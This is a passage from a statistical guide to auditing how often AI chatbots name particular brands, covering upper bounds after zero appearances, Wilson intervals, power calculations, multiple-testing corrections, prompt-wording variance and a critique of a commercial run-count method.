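A chatbot can be right to leave out a company systematically, as one did in an experiment by the agency Fractl that ConsumerAffairs also describes. Fractl invented a company with no website or customers and placed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company. Judged only by inclusion rates, Claude Fable 5 would look biased against the company, even though it gave shoppers the best advice.

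A rate of zero is compatible with many causes, and different tests are needed to separate them.

| Possible reason for the absence | A test that could support or exclude it |
|---|---|
| The list is too short | Ask for ten or twenty brands |
| The model knows too little about the brand | Ask about the brand directly, or use a probe |
| The question doesn't bring the brand to mind | Describe buyers whom it suits |
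| The brand doesn't qualify | Check its availability, safety and existence |
| The pages retrieved don't mention it | Supply pages that do |
| The model disfavors the name itself | Keep the product description and swap the names |
| The company told the chatbot to exclude it | Examine the company's instructions or records |

The probes make it unlikely that the model lacks information about Craftsman, and the brand's higher rate under detailed questions suggests that the bare category question doesn't trigger recall of it. Malthouse and colleagues didn't test a longer list, so a lack of room on the list may also be part of the explanation. Their finding about Google searches doesn't establish the cause either, because people may search for a brand that is good or widely discussed, and the same qualities may make a model more likely to name it. To show that search interest itself matters,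 researchers would have to change it and see whether recommendations changed as a result.

How often a chatbot includes a brand or party isn't enough to show that leaving it out is unfair. That also requires an argument about who loses and what they were owed. If the chatbot recommends five better drills to a professional contractor and leaves out Craftsman, the contractor has no complaint and Craftsman has a weak one. A Dutch voter whose views match the CDA party's but who hears only about the PVV has a much stronger complaint, even if the chatbot includes CDA as often as Craftsman.

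An outside audit is even less able to show intent. A swapped-name test could show that a model treats two identical products differently because of their names, but a model could pick up such a preference from its training text without anyone intending it. Evidence that a company chose to exclude a brand would have to come from inside the company, such as its instructions to the chatbot or its contracts with the brand's competitors.

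## How many runs does it take to measure or compare inclusion rates?

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the question. If a chatbot never names Sennheiser in 29 runs, the auditor can rule out an inclusion rate of 10%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 97 runs, and detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 199 runs before the fall and 199 after it.

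These figures are for one wording and one model at one time. They assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not affect the next.

### Ruling out a rate after no appearances

After seeing no appearances in $n$ runs, an auditor can ask how high a brand's inclusion rate $r$ could be before this result became implausible. Setting the probability of no appearances, $(1-r)^n$, at 5% and solving for $r$ gives an upper bound:

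$$r_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The result is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were at or above this bound, an auditor would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no appearances.

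A simpler version is $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there are more than 30 operations. With fewer runs, it gives a bound that is too high.

| Runs without an appearance | 95% upper bound | $3/n$ |
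|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 1.25% |

If a brand is missing from all five runs, an auditor still can't rule out that it appears in four answers out of ten. The last row matches the number of lists pooled from Malthouse and colleagues, so its 1.2% bound applies to the average rate across their six models. For any one model, with 40 runs, the bound is 7.2%.

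No number of runs brings the bound to zero, so "never" has to mean "less often than some stated rate". Once the auditor chooses that rate, the same formula gives the number of runs needed. Carter and Woolson use it this way for a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a treatment meant to protect their hearing and none loses it, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

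The plan fails if the brand appears even once in the 29 runs, because the auditor can then no longer rule out a rate of 10%. A brand with a 1% rate has a 25% chance of appearing in those runs. A longer plan that allows one appearance is less likely to fail.

| Rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no appearances | Runs needed if one appearance is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
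| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If a brand's true inclusion rate is 1%, an auditor who does 46 runs and allows one appearance has a 92% chance of ruling out an inclusion rate of 10%. Someone who plans to publicly accuse a company may prefer 99% confidence, which raises the figures in the middle column to 44, 90 and 459.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true rate, not the probability that Sennheiser's rate is below this particular bound. To calculate that probability, an auditor needs a prior, which states how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that the prior should include whatever the analyst already knows, since priors designed to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 40 runs without an appearance, for example, two common neutral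 priors give expected rates of 2.4% and 1.2%. Earlier results for similar questions could supply a better prior. In Żatuchin's study of fifty brands, more than half of the brand-question pairs had no appearances.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper bound may backfire when used in a further calculation. Suppose ten headphone brands are missing from the same 40 runs, so each has an upper bound of 7.2%. An analyst who treated those bounds as estimates would expect the ten brands to appear about 29 times in total across 40 runs, when the actual count was zero.

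### Estimating how often a brand appears

When a brand does appear, the auditor needs an interval around its observed share, $\hat{r}$. Most textbooks teach the Wald interval:

$$\hat{r} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n}}$$

The formula is least reliable for rarely named brands, which matter most in an omission audit. If a brand never appears in five runs, the formula gives 0 plus or minus 0, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. A brand with a 10% inclusion rate will be missing from all five runs 59% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval would miss the true rate more than half the time.

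More runs don't reliably fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true value. For a true rate of 0.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% with 592, because the interval calculated from a single appearance then stops just short of 0.5%. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar Bayesian one. For larger samples, a slightly simpler formula gives almost the same answer.

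The Wilson interval contains every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share. For each candidate rate $r$, it uses the standard error that the share would have if $r$ were true, and keeps $r$ if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives

$$\frac{\hat{r} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

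with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If Sennheiser appears in 24 of 40 runs, its observed share is 60% and the interval is 45% to 74%.

| Runs | None observed | 20% observed | 50% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–43% | 4–62% | not possible |
| 10 | 0–28% | 6–51% | 24–76% |
| 40 | 0–9% | 10–35% | 35–65% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 13–29% | 40–60% |
| 400 | 0–1% | 16–24% | 45–55% |

The upper limits for brands with no appearances are mostly a little higher than the one-sided bounds above, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

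Rates near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate precisely than rates in the middle. In the SparkToro test, City of Hope appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers, which gives an interval of 90% to 99%. This is enough to conclude that ChatGPT regularly includes the hospital, but not whether its rate is above or below 95%.

To plan a test, an auditor can choose a margin of error $m$ and use

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}.$$

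If the inclusion rate is 50%, estimating it within 10 percentage points takes 97 runs, and estimating it within 5 points takes 385. The Wilson interval reaches the same margins with about four fewer runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. If the rate is near 10%, a 5-point margin takes only 139 runs, but an auditor who doesn't know the rate in advance should plan for 50%, because that rate requires the most runs.

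Companies that sell tracking publish similar figures, but not all of them are correct. For a rate near 25%, cloro's *AI Visibility Sample Size* gives a margin of about 10 points with 72 answers and 5 points with roughly 300. Both agree with the formula. Evertune's *How many repetitions of a single prompt does it take* uses the car brand Acura, which ChatGPT names in about 10% of answers to a question about SUVs. Its margins of 27 points for five runs and about 6 points for 100 runs are close to the formula's. But it also gives a margin of 12 points for 12 runs, when the formula gives 17 points for 12 runs and requires about 24 runs for a 12-point margin.

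### Comparing two rates

Suppose Sennheiser appears in 50% of runs in March and 30% in April. Both shares have sampling error, and the difference between them has more error than either share alone. Detecting a real change therefore takes more runs than you might expect from the intervals for March and April.

The usual test asks how likely such a difference would be if the true rate had stayed the same, and calls the difference significant if that probability is below 5%. The auditor must also choose the test's power, the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. With true rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their average $\bar{r}$, the number of runs in each condition is

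$$n = \frac{\left[z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)}\right]^2}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The same formula works for comparing two models, or one model with web search on and off.

| Rates compared | Runs per condition, 80% power | Runs per condition, 90% power |
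|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 26 |
| 50% and 30% | 93 | 124 |
| 50% and 40% | 388 | 519 |
| 30% and 20% | 294 | 392 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 266 |
| 5% and 1% | 285 | 381 |

The formula is an approximation, and the numbers in the first row are probably a few runs too low. cloro also gives 294 answers per period to detect a change between 20% and 30%. That figure is right, although cloro sells collected answers and so has a reason to recommend collecting many of them.

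Detecting a ten-point change in inclusion rate takes many runs. An auditor comparing 50% with 40% needs 776 in total. With 40 runs per model, as in the data from Malthouse and colleagues, an auditor has only about a 45% chance of detecting even a difference between 50% and 30%. Forty runs per model are enough to detect a difference between 50% and 20%. The average number of brands per answer needs a separate power calculation.

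A nonsignificant difference between two inclusion rates doesn't show that the rates are equal. If Sennheiser appears in about half of 93 runs in each of two months, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 14. An auditor can report that a larger change is unlikely, but not that the rate stayed the same.

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap is too strict. Suppose a brand appears in 50 of 100 runs in March and 36 of 100 in April. The 95% Wilson intervals are 40–60% and 27–46%, which overlap by about 5 points. Yet by the two-proportion test, the chance of a difference this large would be just under 5% if the underlying rate had not changed.

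In one batch of 200 questions about running gear in Sielinski's *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, the website of Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations (interval 5.5–12.5%) and that of Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0–8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that nobody could say which site was ahead. But Tom's Guide remained the most cited site through 25 further batches collected ten minutes apart, with a share between 9.4% and 12.5%, so its lead was probably real. He is still right that a single batch leaves a lot of uncertainty.

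The two websites also competed within the same answers, whereas the two-proportion formula assumes separate sets of runs. The same problem arises when an auditor asks whether a chatbot names Sony more often than Bose. Runs that name both brands, or neither, don't show which one is named more often. Suppose that in 100 runs, 60 name both, 20 name neither, 15 name only Sony and 5 name only Bose. Treating Sony's 75% and Bose's 65% as rates from separate runs implies that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. The correct comparison uses only the 20 runs that name just one of the brands. If each brand were equally likely to be the one named, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time.

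### Testing many brands at once

An audit of headphones might test 20 brands for a change between March and April. If none of the rates has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect one false finding on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A dashboard that ran these 20 tests every day would raise about seven false alarms a week.

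The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 brands, a difference counts only if the probability of one at least that large arising by chance is below 0.05/20, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. This holds even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because brands compete for places on the same list.

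The stricter threshold requires more runs. It raises $z_{\alpha}$ from 1.96 to 3.02, so detecting a difference between 50% and 30% takes about 178 runs per condition instead of 93. For 20% against 10%, the number rises from 199 to about 380. Because every run provides data on all the brands, the total doesn't grow 20-fold.

Upper bounds also need to be adjusted for the number of brands. An auditor needs 29 runs without an appearance to rule out an inclusion rate of 10% or more for one missing brand with 95% confidence. For 20 missing brands, the auditor needs 57 runs in which none of them appears to be 95% confident that all 20 claims are correct.

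Bonferroni can be too cautious for an auditor looking for leads. A less strict approach controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of an audit's findings that are false. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the $m$ brands from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The auditor then compares the first p-value with $0.05/m$, the second with $2 \times 0.05/m$, and so on, and reports every brand up to and including the last one that meets its threshold.

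Take 20 brands whose five smallest p-values are the ones in this example, with the rest above 5%.

| Brand | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Second | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Third | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Fourth | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Fifth | 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five brands. Bonferroni leaves one and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. The standard proof of Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, so it may not apply here, because one brand can displace another when they compete for places. A more conservative variant covers any kind of dependence, but testing the four brands on fresh runs would be a more convincing check.

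The right correction depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An accusation that a chatbot has dropped a particular company calls for Bonferroni. A less strict correction is enough for a list of brands to retest, where a few false entries are acceptable. An auditor who named a single brand before collecting any data needs no correction. With either correction, $m$ has to include every brand tested, not just those that look interesting afterwards.

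### Why the number of runs should be fixed in advance

Graphite's *demystifying randomness in ai* recommends at least ten runs for a quick estimate, then more runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

Sielinski advises against adding questions until the confidence interval is narrow enough and then stopping. In his SearchGPT data, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as he added questions, so stopping at a narrow point would have overstated the precision. He recommends choosing a fixed sample size from earlier measurements of the same platform and topic. However, his batches contained many different questions, and he thinks the shifts probably arose because similar questions were next to each other. That can't happen when an auditor repeats one wording, so his warning is weaker for such a test.

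Stopping once the confidence interval reaches a chosen width does little harm if the runs are independent and the auditor uses the Wilson interval. With the Wald interval, this rule can fail badly. If a brand is missing from the first ten runs, its Wald interval has zero width, so the auditor would stop immediately.

Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant raises the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who collects up to 100 runs per condition and tests after every 20 has about a 14% chance of one, not 5%. Tests for missing brands have the same weakness. Suppose an auditor plans 29 runs to rule out a 10% rate, sees one appearance, and carries on to 46 in the hope of seeing no more. This policy wrongly rules out a true rate of 10% in 7.2% of audits. Planning 46 runs from the start would have kept the error below 5%. Auditors who want to look at results along the way can use sequential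 tests, which have stricter thresholds, but they must still write down the rule before the first run.

### When runs are not independent

All of these numbers are too low if the runs are more alike than independent draws would be. In the most extreme case, a service stores an answer and returns copies of it. A hundred copies contain no more information than one. If a brand is missing from that answer, an auditor who counted the copies as 100 runs would put the upper bound on its inclusion rate at 3%, when the correct figure is 95%. Identical wording in long answers is a clear sign of copying. Dependence is harder to spot when runs draw on the same retrieved pages.

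The evidence is mixed. Sielinski found nine websites with exactly the same number of SearchGPT citations in all nine daily batches about multivitamins. He infers that SearchGPT answers certain questions identically every time, although equal counts don't prove this. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answers collected a few minutes apart were at least as similar as answers collected closer together. This is evidence against drift within a batch, but the comparison couldn't detect an influence shared by all the batch's runs.

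An auditor can check whether runs are independent by dividing them into batches collected at different moments. If a brand has a 50% rate and the runs are independent, its count in batches of ten should have a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the standard deviation across ten batches is 3 instead, the variance is 3.6 times as large as it should be, and the 100 runs give only as much information as about 28 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 17. This correction is rough with only ten batches, but it is much better than none.

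The auditor can't run this check on a brand that never appears, because its count is zero in every batch. The auditor has to check brands that appear sometimes and assume the missing brand would behave similarly.

Even with independent runs, the result applies only to the time of the test. In Sielinski's data, *National Geographic*'s website received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders on the first day, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%. Its share was close to zero on the other eight days, and the average over all nine was 0.5%. Asking more questions on the first day would have narrowed the interval but would not have revealed that the share would drop the next day.

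### What five runs can show

Mike Sonders, in Search Engine Land, recommends running each important question about five times whenever a company collects data. His aim is to sort brands into three tiers, with inclusion rates under 20%, from 20% to 80%, and 80% or more. He says that getting anything close to a statistically significant score takes at least dozens of runs and perhaps more than 100, which he considers impractical for most people.

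In five runs, a brand falls into the lowest tier if it never appears, the middle tier if it appears one to three times, and the top tier if it appears four or five times. The chance of landing in each tier depends on the brand's true inclusion rate.

| True inclusion rate | Correct tier | No appearances | 1–3 appearances | 4–5 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lowest | 77% | 23% | Under 1% |
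| 15% | Lowest | 44% | 55% | Under 1% |
| 50% | Middle | 3% | 78% | 19% |
| 70% | Middle | Under 1% | 47% | 53% |
| 90% | Top | Under 1% | 8% | 92% |

The method works fairly well for brands whose rates are far from the tier boundaries and badly for those near them. A brand with a 70% rate is slightly more likely to land in the top tier than in its own. Serious errors are rare, though. A brand with an 80% rate would be missing from all five runs only once in 3,125 attempts, so absence from all five is good evidence that a brand isn't one of the regulars.

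If a brand appears in none of five runs, the upper bound on its true inclusion rate is still 45%, so Sonders goes too far when he says that five runs give a reasonable sense of whether a brand "never" appears. Five runs are also nearly useless for tracking changes from month to month. With five runs each month, an exact test would find a significant change only if a brand went from no appearances to at least four, from one to five, or the reverse. If the true rate fell from 50% to 30%, the test would have about a 4% chance of detecting the change.

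Five runs are still useful as a first stage. Suppose a company has 40 questions and expects its brand to appear in answers to all of them. Running each question five times takes 200 runs. If the brand is missing from all five runs for six questions, 59 new runs of each of those six can rule out a 5% rate, for a total of 554 runs. Running all 40 questions 59 times would take 2,360. To be 95% confident in all six conclusions together, the company would need 94 new runs of each of the six, or 764 runs in total. It must leave the first five runs out of these calculations, because it chose the six questions based on the brand's absence from those runs. The first stage will catch every question for which the chatbot never names the brand, since the brand will be missing from all five runs.

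## Should an audit add runs, wordings, models or days?

The sample sizes above are for a single wording. Suppose an auditor asks "What are the best headphones for travel?" 1,000 times and Sennheiser appears in 70% of the answers. The auditor knows the inclusion rate for that sentence to within about 3 percentage points. But travellers type many other sentences, and the rate for those could be 40% or 90%. Another 1,000 runs of the same sentence wouldn't help estimate those rates. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot responds to a need should usually use extra runs to test new wordings.

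### Why new wordings help more than repeats

Suppose the auditor draws $m$ wordings at random from those customers use, runs each one $n$ times and averages the results. The error of that average depends on two variances. The between-wording variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much the true inclusion rate differs from one wording to another. The run variance, $\sigma_r^2$, measures how much answers to the same wording differ, counting 1 if an answer names the brand and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the average is

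$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}.$$

Extra runs of the same wordings shrink only the second term, while extra wordings shrink both.

Take a brand with an average rate of 50% and a between-wording variance of 0.04, which means that the rates for individual wordings typically lie about 20 points from the average. The run variance is then 0.21, because the two variances must add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no result with a 50% chance. With 100 runs to spend, the auditor could choose among these designs:

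| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.5 points |
| 5 | 20 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |

Even a million runs of one wording would leave a standard error of 20 points. An auditor who ignored the differences between wordings would calculate a standard error of about 4.6 points from the 100 runs in the first row, and would be far too confident in the estimate for the need as a whole.

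*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same mistake with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 of these contests using five versions of the instructions. A 95% interval from one judge and one version should contain the average over all fifteen combinations 95% of the time. With a sample of 2,000 contests, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result of that one combination.

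For a fixed number of runs, using each wording once always gives the smallest error for the average. But with only one run per wording, as in SparkToro's test of human-written questions, the auditor can't tell whether a brand appears half the time under every wording or always under half of them. If a study doesn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs, the differences between wordings also look larger than they are. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how wording affects benchmark scores, therefore treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

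New wordings also take work, since someone has to collect them and check that they express the same need. If a new wording costs as much as $c$ runs, the cheapest design for a given precision uses

$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_w^2}}$$

runs of each. In the example, that is about two runs if a wording costs as much as one run, five if it costs as much as five, and ten if it costs as much as twenty.

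### How much wording matters in practice

Wording appears to have a large effect on brand lists. Jack and colleagues took about 20 commercial questions, wrote about five variants of each, and ran every variant 20 times on three set-ups of OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. Lists from cosmetic rewordings had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.36), compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeats of one wording. Changing the provider but not the wording altered the lists slightly less than cosmetic rewording did, with a similarity of 0.33. Rewordings that added a constraint, such as a region or a company size, had a similarity of 0.14. Telling the models to reason for longer made almost no difference.

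If lists are equally long, these scores mean that 67% to 76% of brands recur when the wording stays the same and 45% recur when it changes cosmetically. In the example with variances of 0.04 and 0.21, a brand that appears in one answer has a 58% chance of appearing in another answer to the same wording and a 50% chance of appearing in an answer to a new wording. Wording therefore seems to have mattered much more in these data than in the example.

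But part of the gap may have other causes. The repeats came from a separate set of 50 questions, which may have been easier to answer consistently. The cosmetic changes also included a switch from "recommend a CRM" to "compare top CRMs". A model could reasonably answer the first with one product and the second with several, and lists of different lengths overlap less.

Adding randomly drawn wordings makes an average more precise, however many ways buyers can phrase a need. In the example, 100 wordings give a standard error of 5 points whether buyers use a thousand phrasings or a billion, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. Jack and colleagues conclude that adding wordings is unlikely to make the tracking of brand mentions reliable. Their argument, that a larger sample reduces the error only in proportion to the share of possible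 phrasings it covers, is wrong for an average.

Drawing the wordings at random is harder, because outsiders have no complete list of what people type. Asking a panel of customers to write their own questions is probably the best substitute. Twenty variations that an auditor invents quickly may resemble one another much more than real questions do, so they would understate the variance between wordings. The objection about coverage does apply to a claim that a chatbot never names a brand under any wording, since one untested wording could disprove it.

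Wording matters less for some other outcomes. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) ran ten prompts 100 times each on twelve models. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 44%. An auditor therefore has to measure the variance in a pilot that uses the same outcome as the main test, rather than take it from another study.

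### The Dice Roll Method

Żatuchin's Dice Roll Method is a procedure for calculating how many runs a brand audit needs. An auditor pilots each question with about ten runs, estimates two variances, and calculates the number of runs from their ratio. Żatuchin developed the method by reanalysing five studies from the same research group, with about 190,000 observations in total and between 5 and 40 runs per question. The corrected version of the paper withdraws the fixed numbers of runs that the first version recommended.

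Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product. The company benefits if customers accept repeated questioning as a sound way to measure brands, but some of the corrected results imply that customers need fewer runs than the first version suggested.

The method's basic unit is a cell, which is one question on one model. Cells differ in their true averages, with variance $\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2$, and runs within a cell differ from one another, with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. With $n$ runs per cell, the generalizability coefficient is

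$$G = \frac{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/n}.$$

It gives the share of the variation between observed cell averages that reflects real differences between cells. At 1, all the observed differences are real, and at 0 they are all noise. Żatuchin takes 0.80 as good enough for comparing groups of cells. Setting $G$ to 0.80 and solving for $n$ gives the pilot rule:

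$$n = 4\,\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}$$

For a coefficient of 0.90, the 4 becomes a 9.

Żatuchin applied the rule to two sets of answers. One came from the 250 questions in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, each run five times on three models. The other came from five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts, each run ten times on Gemini. The outcome in both is the number of brands in an answer, on a logarithmic scale.

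| | 250 different questions, three models | Five versions of one question, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 3,614 | 50 |
| Variance between cells | 0.414 | 0.006 |
| Run variance | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Coefficient at five runs | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Runs for a coefficient of 0.80 | 1 | 56 |

The run variance is almost identical in the two columns, so Gemini's answers about gifts were not unusually erratic. The coefficient is low because the five versions, which differed in who would receive the gift, led to nearly the same number of brands, so even small random variation hides which version produces more. By contrast, the 250 questions differed so much that a single run was enough to tell most of them apart. The 50 answers about gifts are also too few for precise estimates. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.00 to 0.52, and the one for the number of runs has no upper limit.

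The pilot rule therefore gives the number of runs needed to tell cells apart, not to estimate an average over wordings. When wordings differ little, telling them apart takes many runs, but a few wordings are enough for a good average. When they differ a lot, fewer runs are enough to tell them apart, but a good average takes more wordings. In the example with variances of 0.04 and 0.21, the pilot rule requires 21 runs of each wording. With 100 runs in total, an auditor who followed it could test only four or five wordings, and the standard error of the average would be about 10 points instead of 5.

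### A steady count can hide unsteady brands

An audit can have a high coefficient for the number of brands and still measure the omission of a particular brand poorly. If one answer names Sony, Bose and Sennheiser and the next names Sony, Bose and JBL, the count is three both times. A chatbot could always name exactly three brands in answer to one question and eight in answer to another, while changing most of the names each time. The coefficient would be 1, but a single run would be a poor guide to whether Sennheiser usually appears.

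An auditor can apply the rule to one brand by scoring each answer 1 or 0 for that brand. In the example, five runs of each wording then give a coefficient of only 0.49. If the brand never appears, both variances are zero and the rule gives no result, so the auditor must use the upper bounds for brands with no appearances.

The method's protocol also sets the temperature at 0.3. Consumer websites may use a higher temperature, which would make lists more variable, so a pilot at 0.3 could underestimate how many runs are needed there.

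### Runs for comparing two conditions

Żatuchin plans comparisons separately, because a coefficient near 1 doesn't guarantee enough power to detect a difference between two conditions. To estimate power, Żatuchin simulated audits that asked one model one question under two conditions, such as a gift for a man and a gift for a woman, and repeated each design 20,000 times. The outcome was again the number of brands.

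The simulation measures effect size with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. For a large effect (0.474), a standard rank test had only 15% to 19% power with five runs per condition and 43% to 63% with ten. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs per condition for a large effect, at least 30 for a medium one (0.33) and more than 40 for a small one (0.147). With three runs per condition, the rank test can't give a significant result whatever the answers are.

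For a single brand, scored 1 if listed and 0 if not, Cliff's delta is the difference between two inclusion rates. A large effect is then a difference of 47.4 percentage points, such as 73.7% against 26.3%. The two-proportion formula gives 17 runs per condition to detect it, which agrees well with the simulation. But few audits look for a difference that large, and telling 50% from 30% takes 93 runs per condition.

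Statistical power was far higher when Żatuchin simulated eight questions on three models and tested them together. Running each question five times on each model gave 120 answers per condition, and the test almost always detected a large effect. Żatuchin regards these power figures as an upper limit for audits of a single question.

### Does the rule work on other data?

After registering the analysis plan, Żatuchin checked the method on three public data sets from other researchers. One has 100 rounds of political questions that ChatGPT answered in different roles, another has political tests that 24 models each took ten times, and the third has ten repeats of benchmark tasks at temperature 0. Żatuchin estimated the variances from the first ten runs and used them to predict the reliability of averages over different numbers of runs. Of 39 predictions, 37 met the registered standard of falling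 within 0.05 of the observed reliability, and the other two met it partly. In the data set with 100 rounds, predictions for averages over 20 and 50 runs were off by at most 0.038.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on answers from language models, since it might have failed if runs depended strongly on one another. It is weaker support for a new method, because the formula for predicting reliability from a short test is more than a century old. None of the data sets concerns brands, because Żatuchin found no public collection of repeated brand questions from another group.

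The validation also showed why no single number of runs fits every audit. Żatuchin had predicted that five runs would always give a coefficient below 0.80, but the prediction failed in all three data sets. Five runs gave a coefficient above 0.99 for every model on the benchmark tasks but only about 0.07 for one small model on the political tests.

### Mixed models

The formulas so far assume that every wording has the same number of runs. A mixed model relaxes this and estimates the two variances together. For one brand on one chatbot, it could take the form

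$$\log\frac{r_w}{1-r_w} = \mu + u_w,$$

where $r_w$ is the inclusion rate under wording $w$, $\mu$ sets the typical level, and $u_w$ is that wording's departure from it. The auditor treats the departures as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. The logarithm keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from NIST, the United States' standards institute, recommends models of this kind for AI benchmarks. It distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, and shows that the second has a wider margin of error. The same distinction applies to brand audits. An auditor can estimate Sennheiser's average rate over the 20 wordings tested or its rate over all the ways customers might ask, and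 the audit report should state which one its interval covers.

Separating the variances can also reveal differences that an average hides. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. The tested models averaged about 83% on both. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their results varied more across the table questions. Two brands can likewise have the same average inclusion rate although only one brand's rate depends on the question, and the auditor has reason to study particular wordings only for that brand.

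A mixed model gives narrower intervals than a simple average if its assumptions hold, but its assumption of a bell curve may be a poor one for brands. In Żatuchin's forecasting study, the brand appeared in all twelve answers or in none for 183 of 216 brand-question pairs. If the same holds for wordings, most rates lie near 0% or 100%.

A simpler method doesn't need the bell curve. The auditor calculates the brand's share for each of the $m$ wordings and averages the shares. The standard error is the standard deviation of those shares divided by $\sqrt{m}$. NIST confirms that this kind of average gives valid intervals for the wider population of questions. The method works best with at least a few dozen wordings.

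### Why models need separate results

Averaging over wordings makes sense because an auditor wants to generalise to the many wordings customers use. But an auditor usually wants results for ChatGPT or Gemini themselves, not for a population of chatbots from which they are random draws. Messing accordingly treats models as fixed choices. Żatuchin calls for fixed treatment in one part of the paper but random treatment in the protocol. Fixed treatment is better for most brand audits, partly because two or three models are far too few to estimate the variance between models.

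Chatbots can also differ widely in how often they mention a brand. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that, for questions that named no brand, tracked brands appeared in 34% to 47% of Claude's answers but only 9% to 22% of those from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. If a brand appears in 40% of Claude's answers and 12% of each of the others', its average is 19%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the four chatbots.

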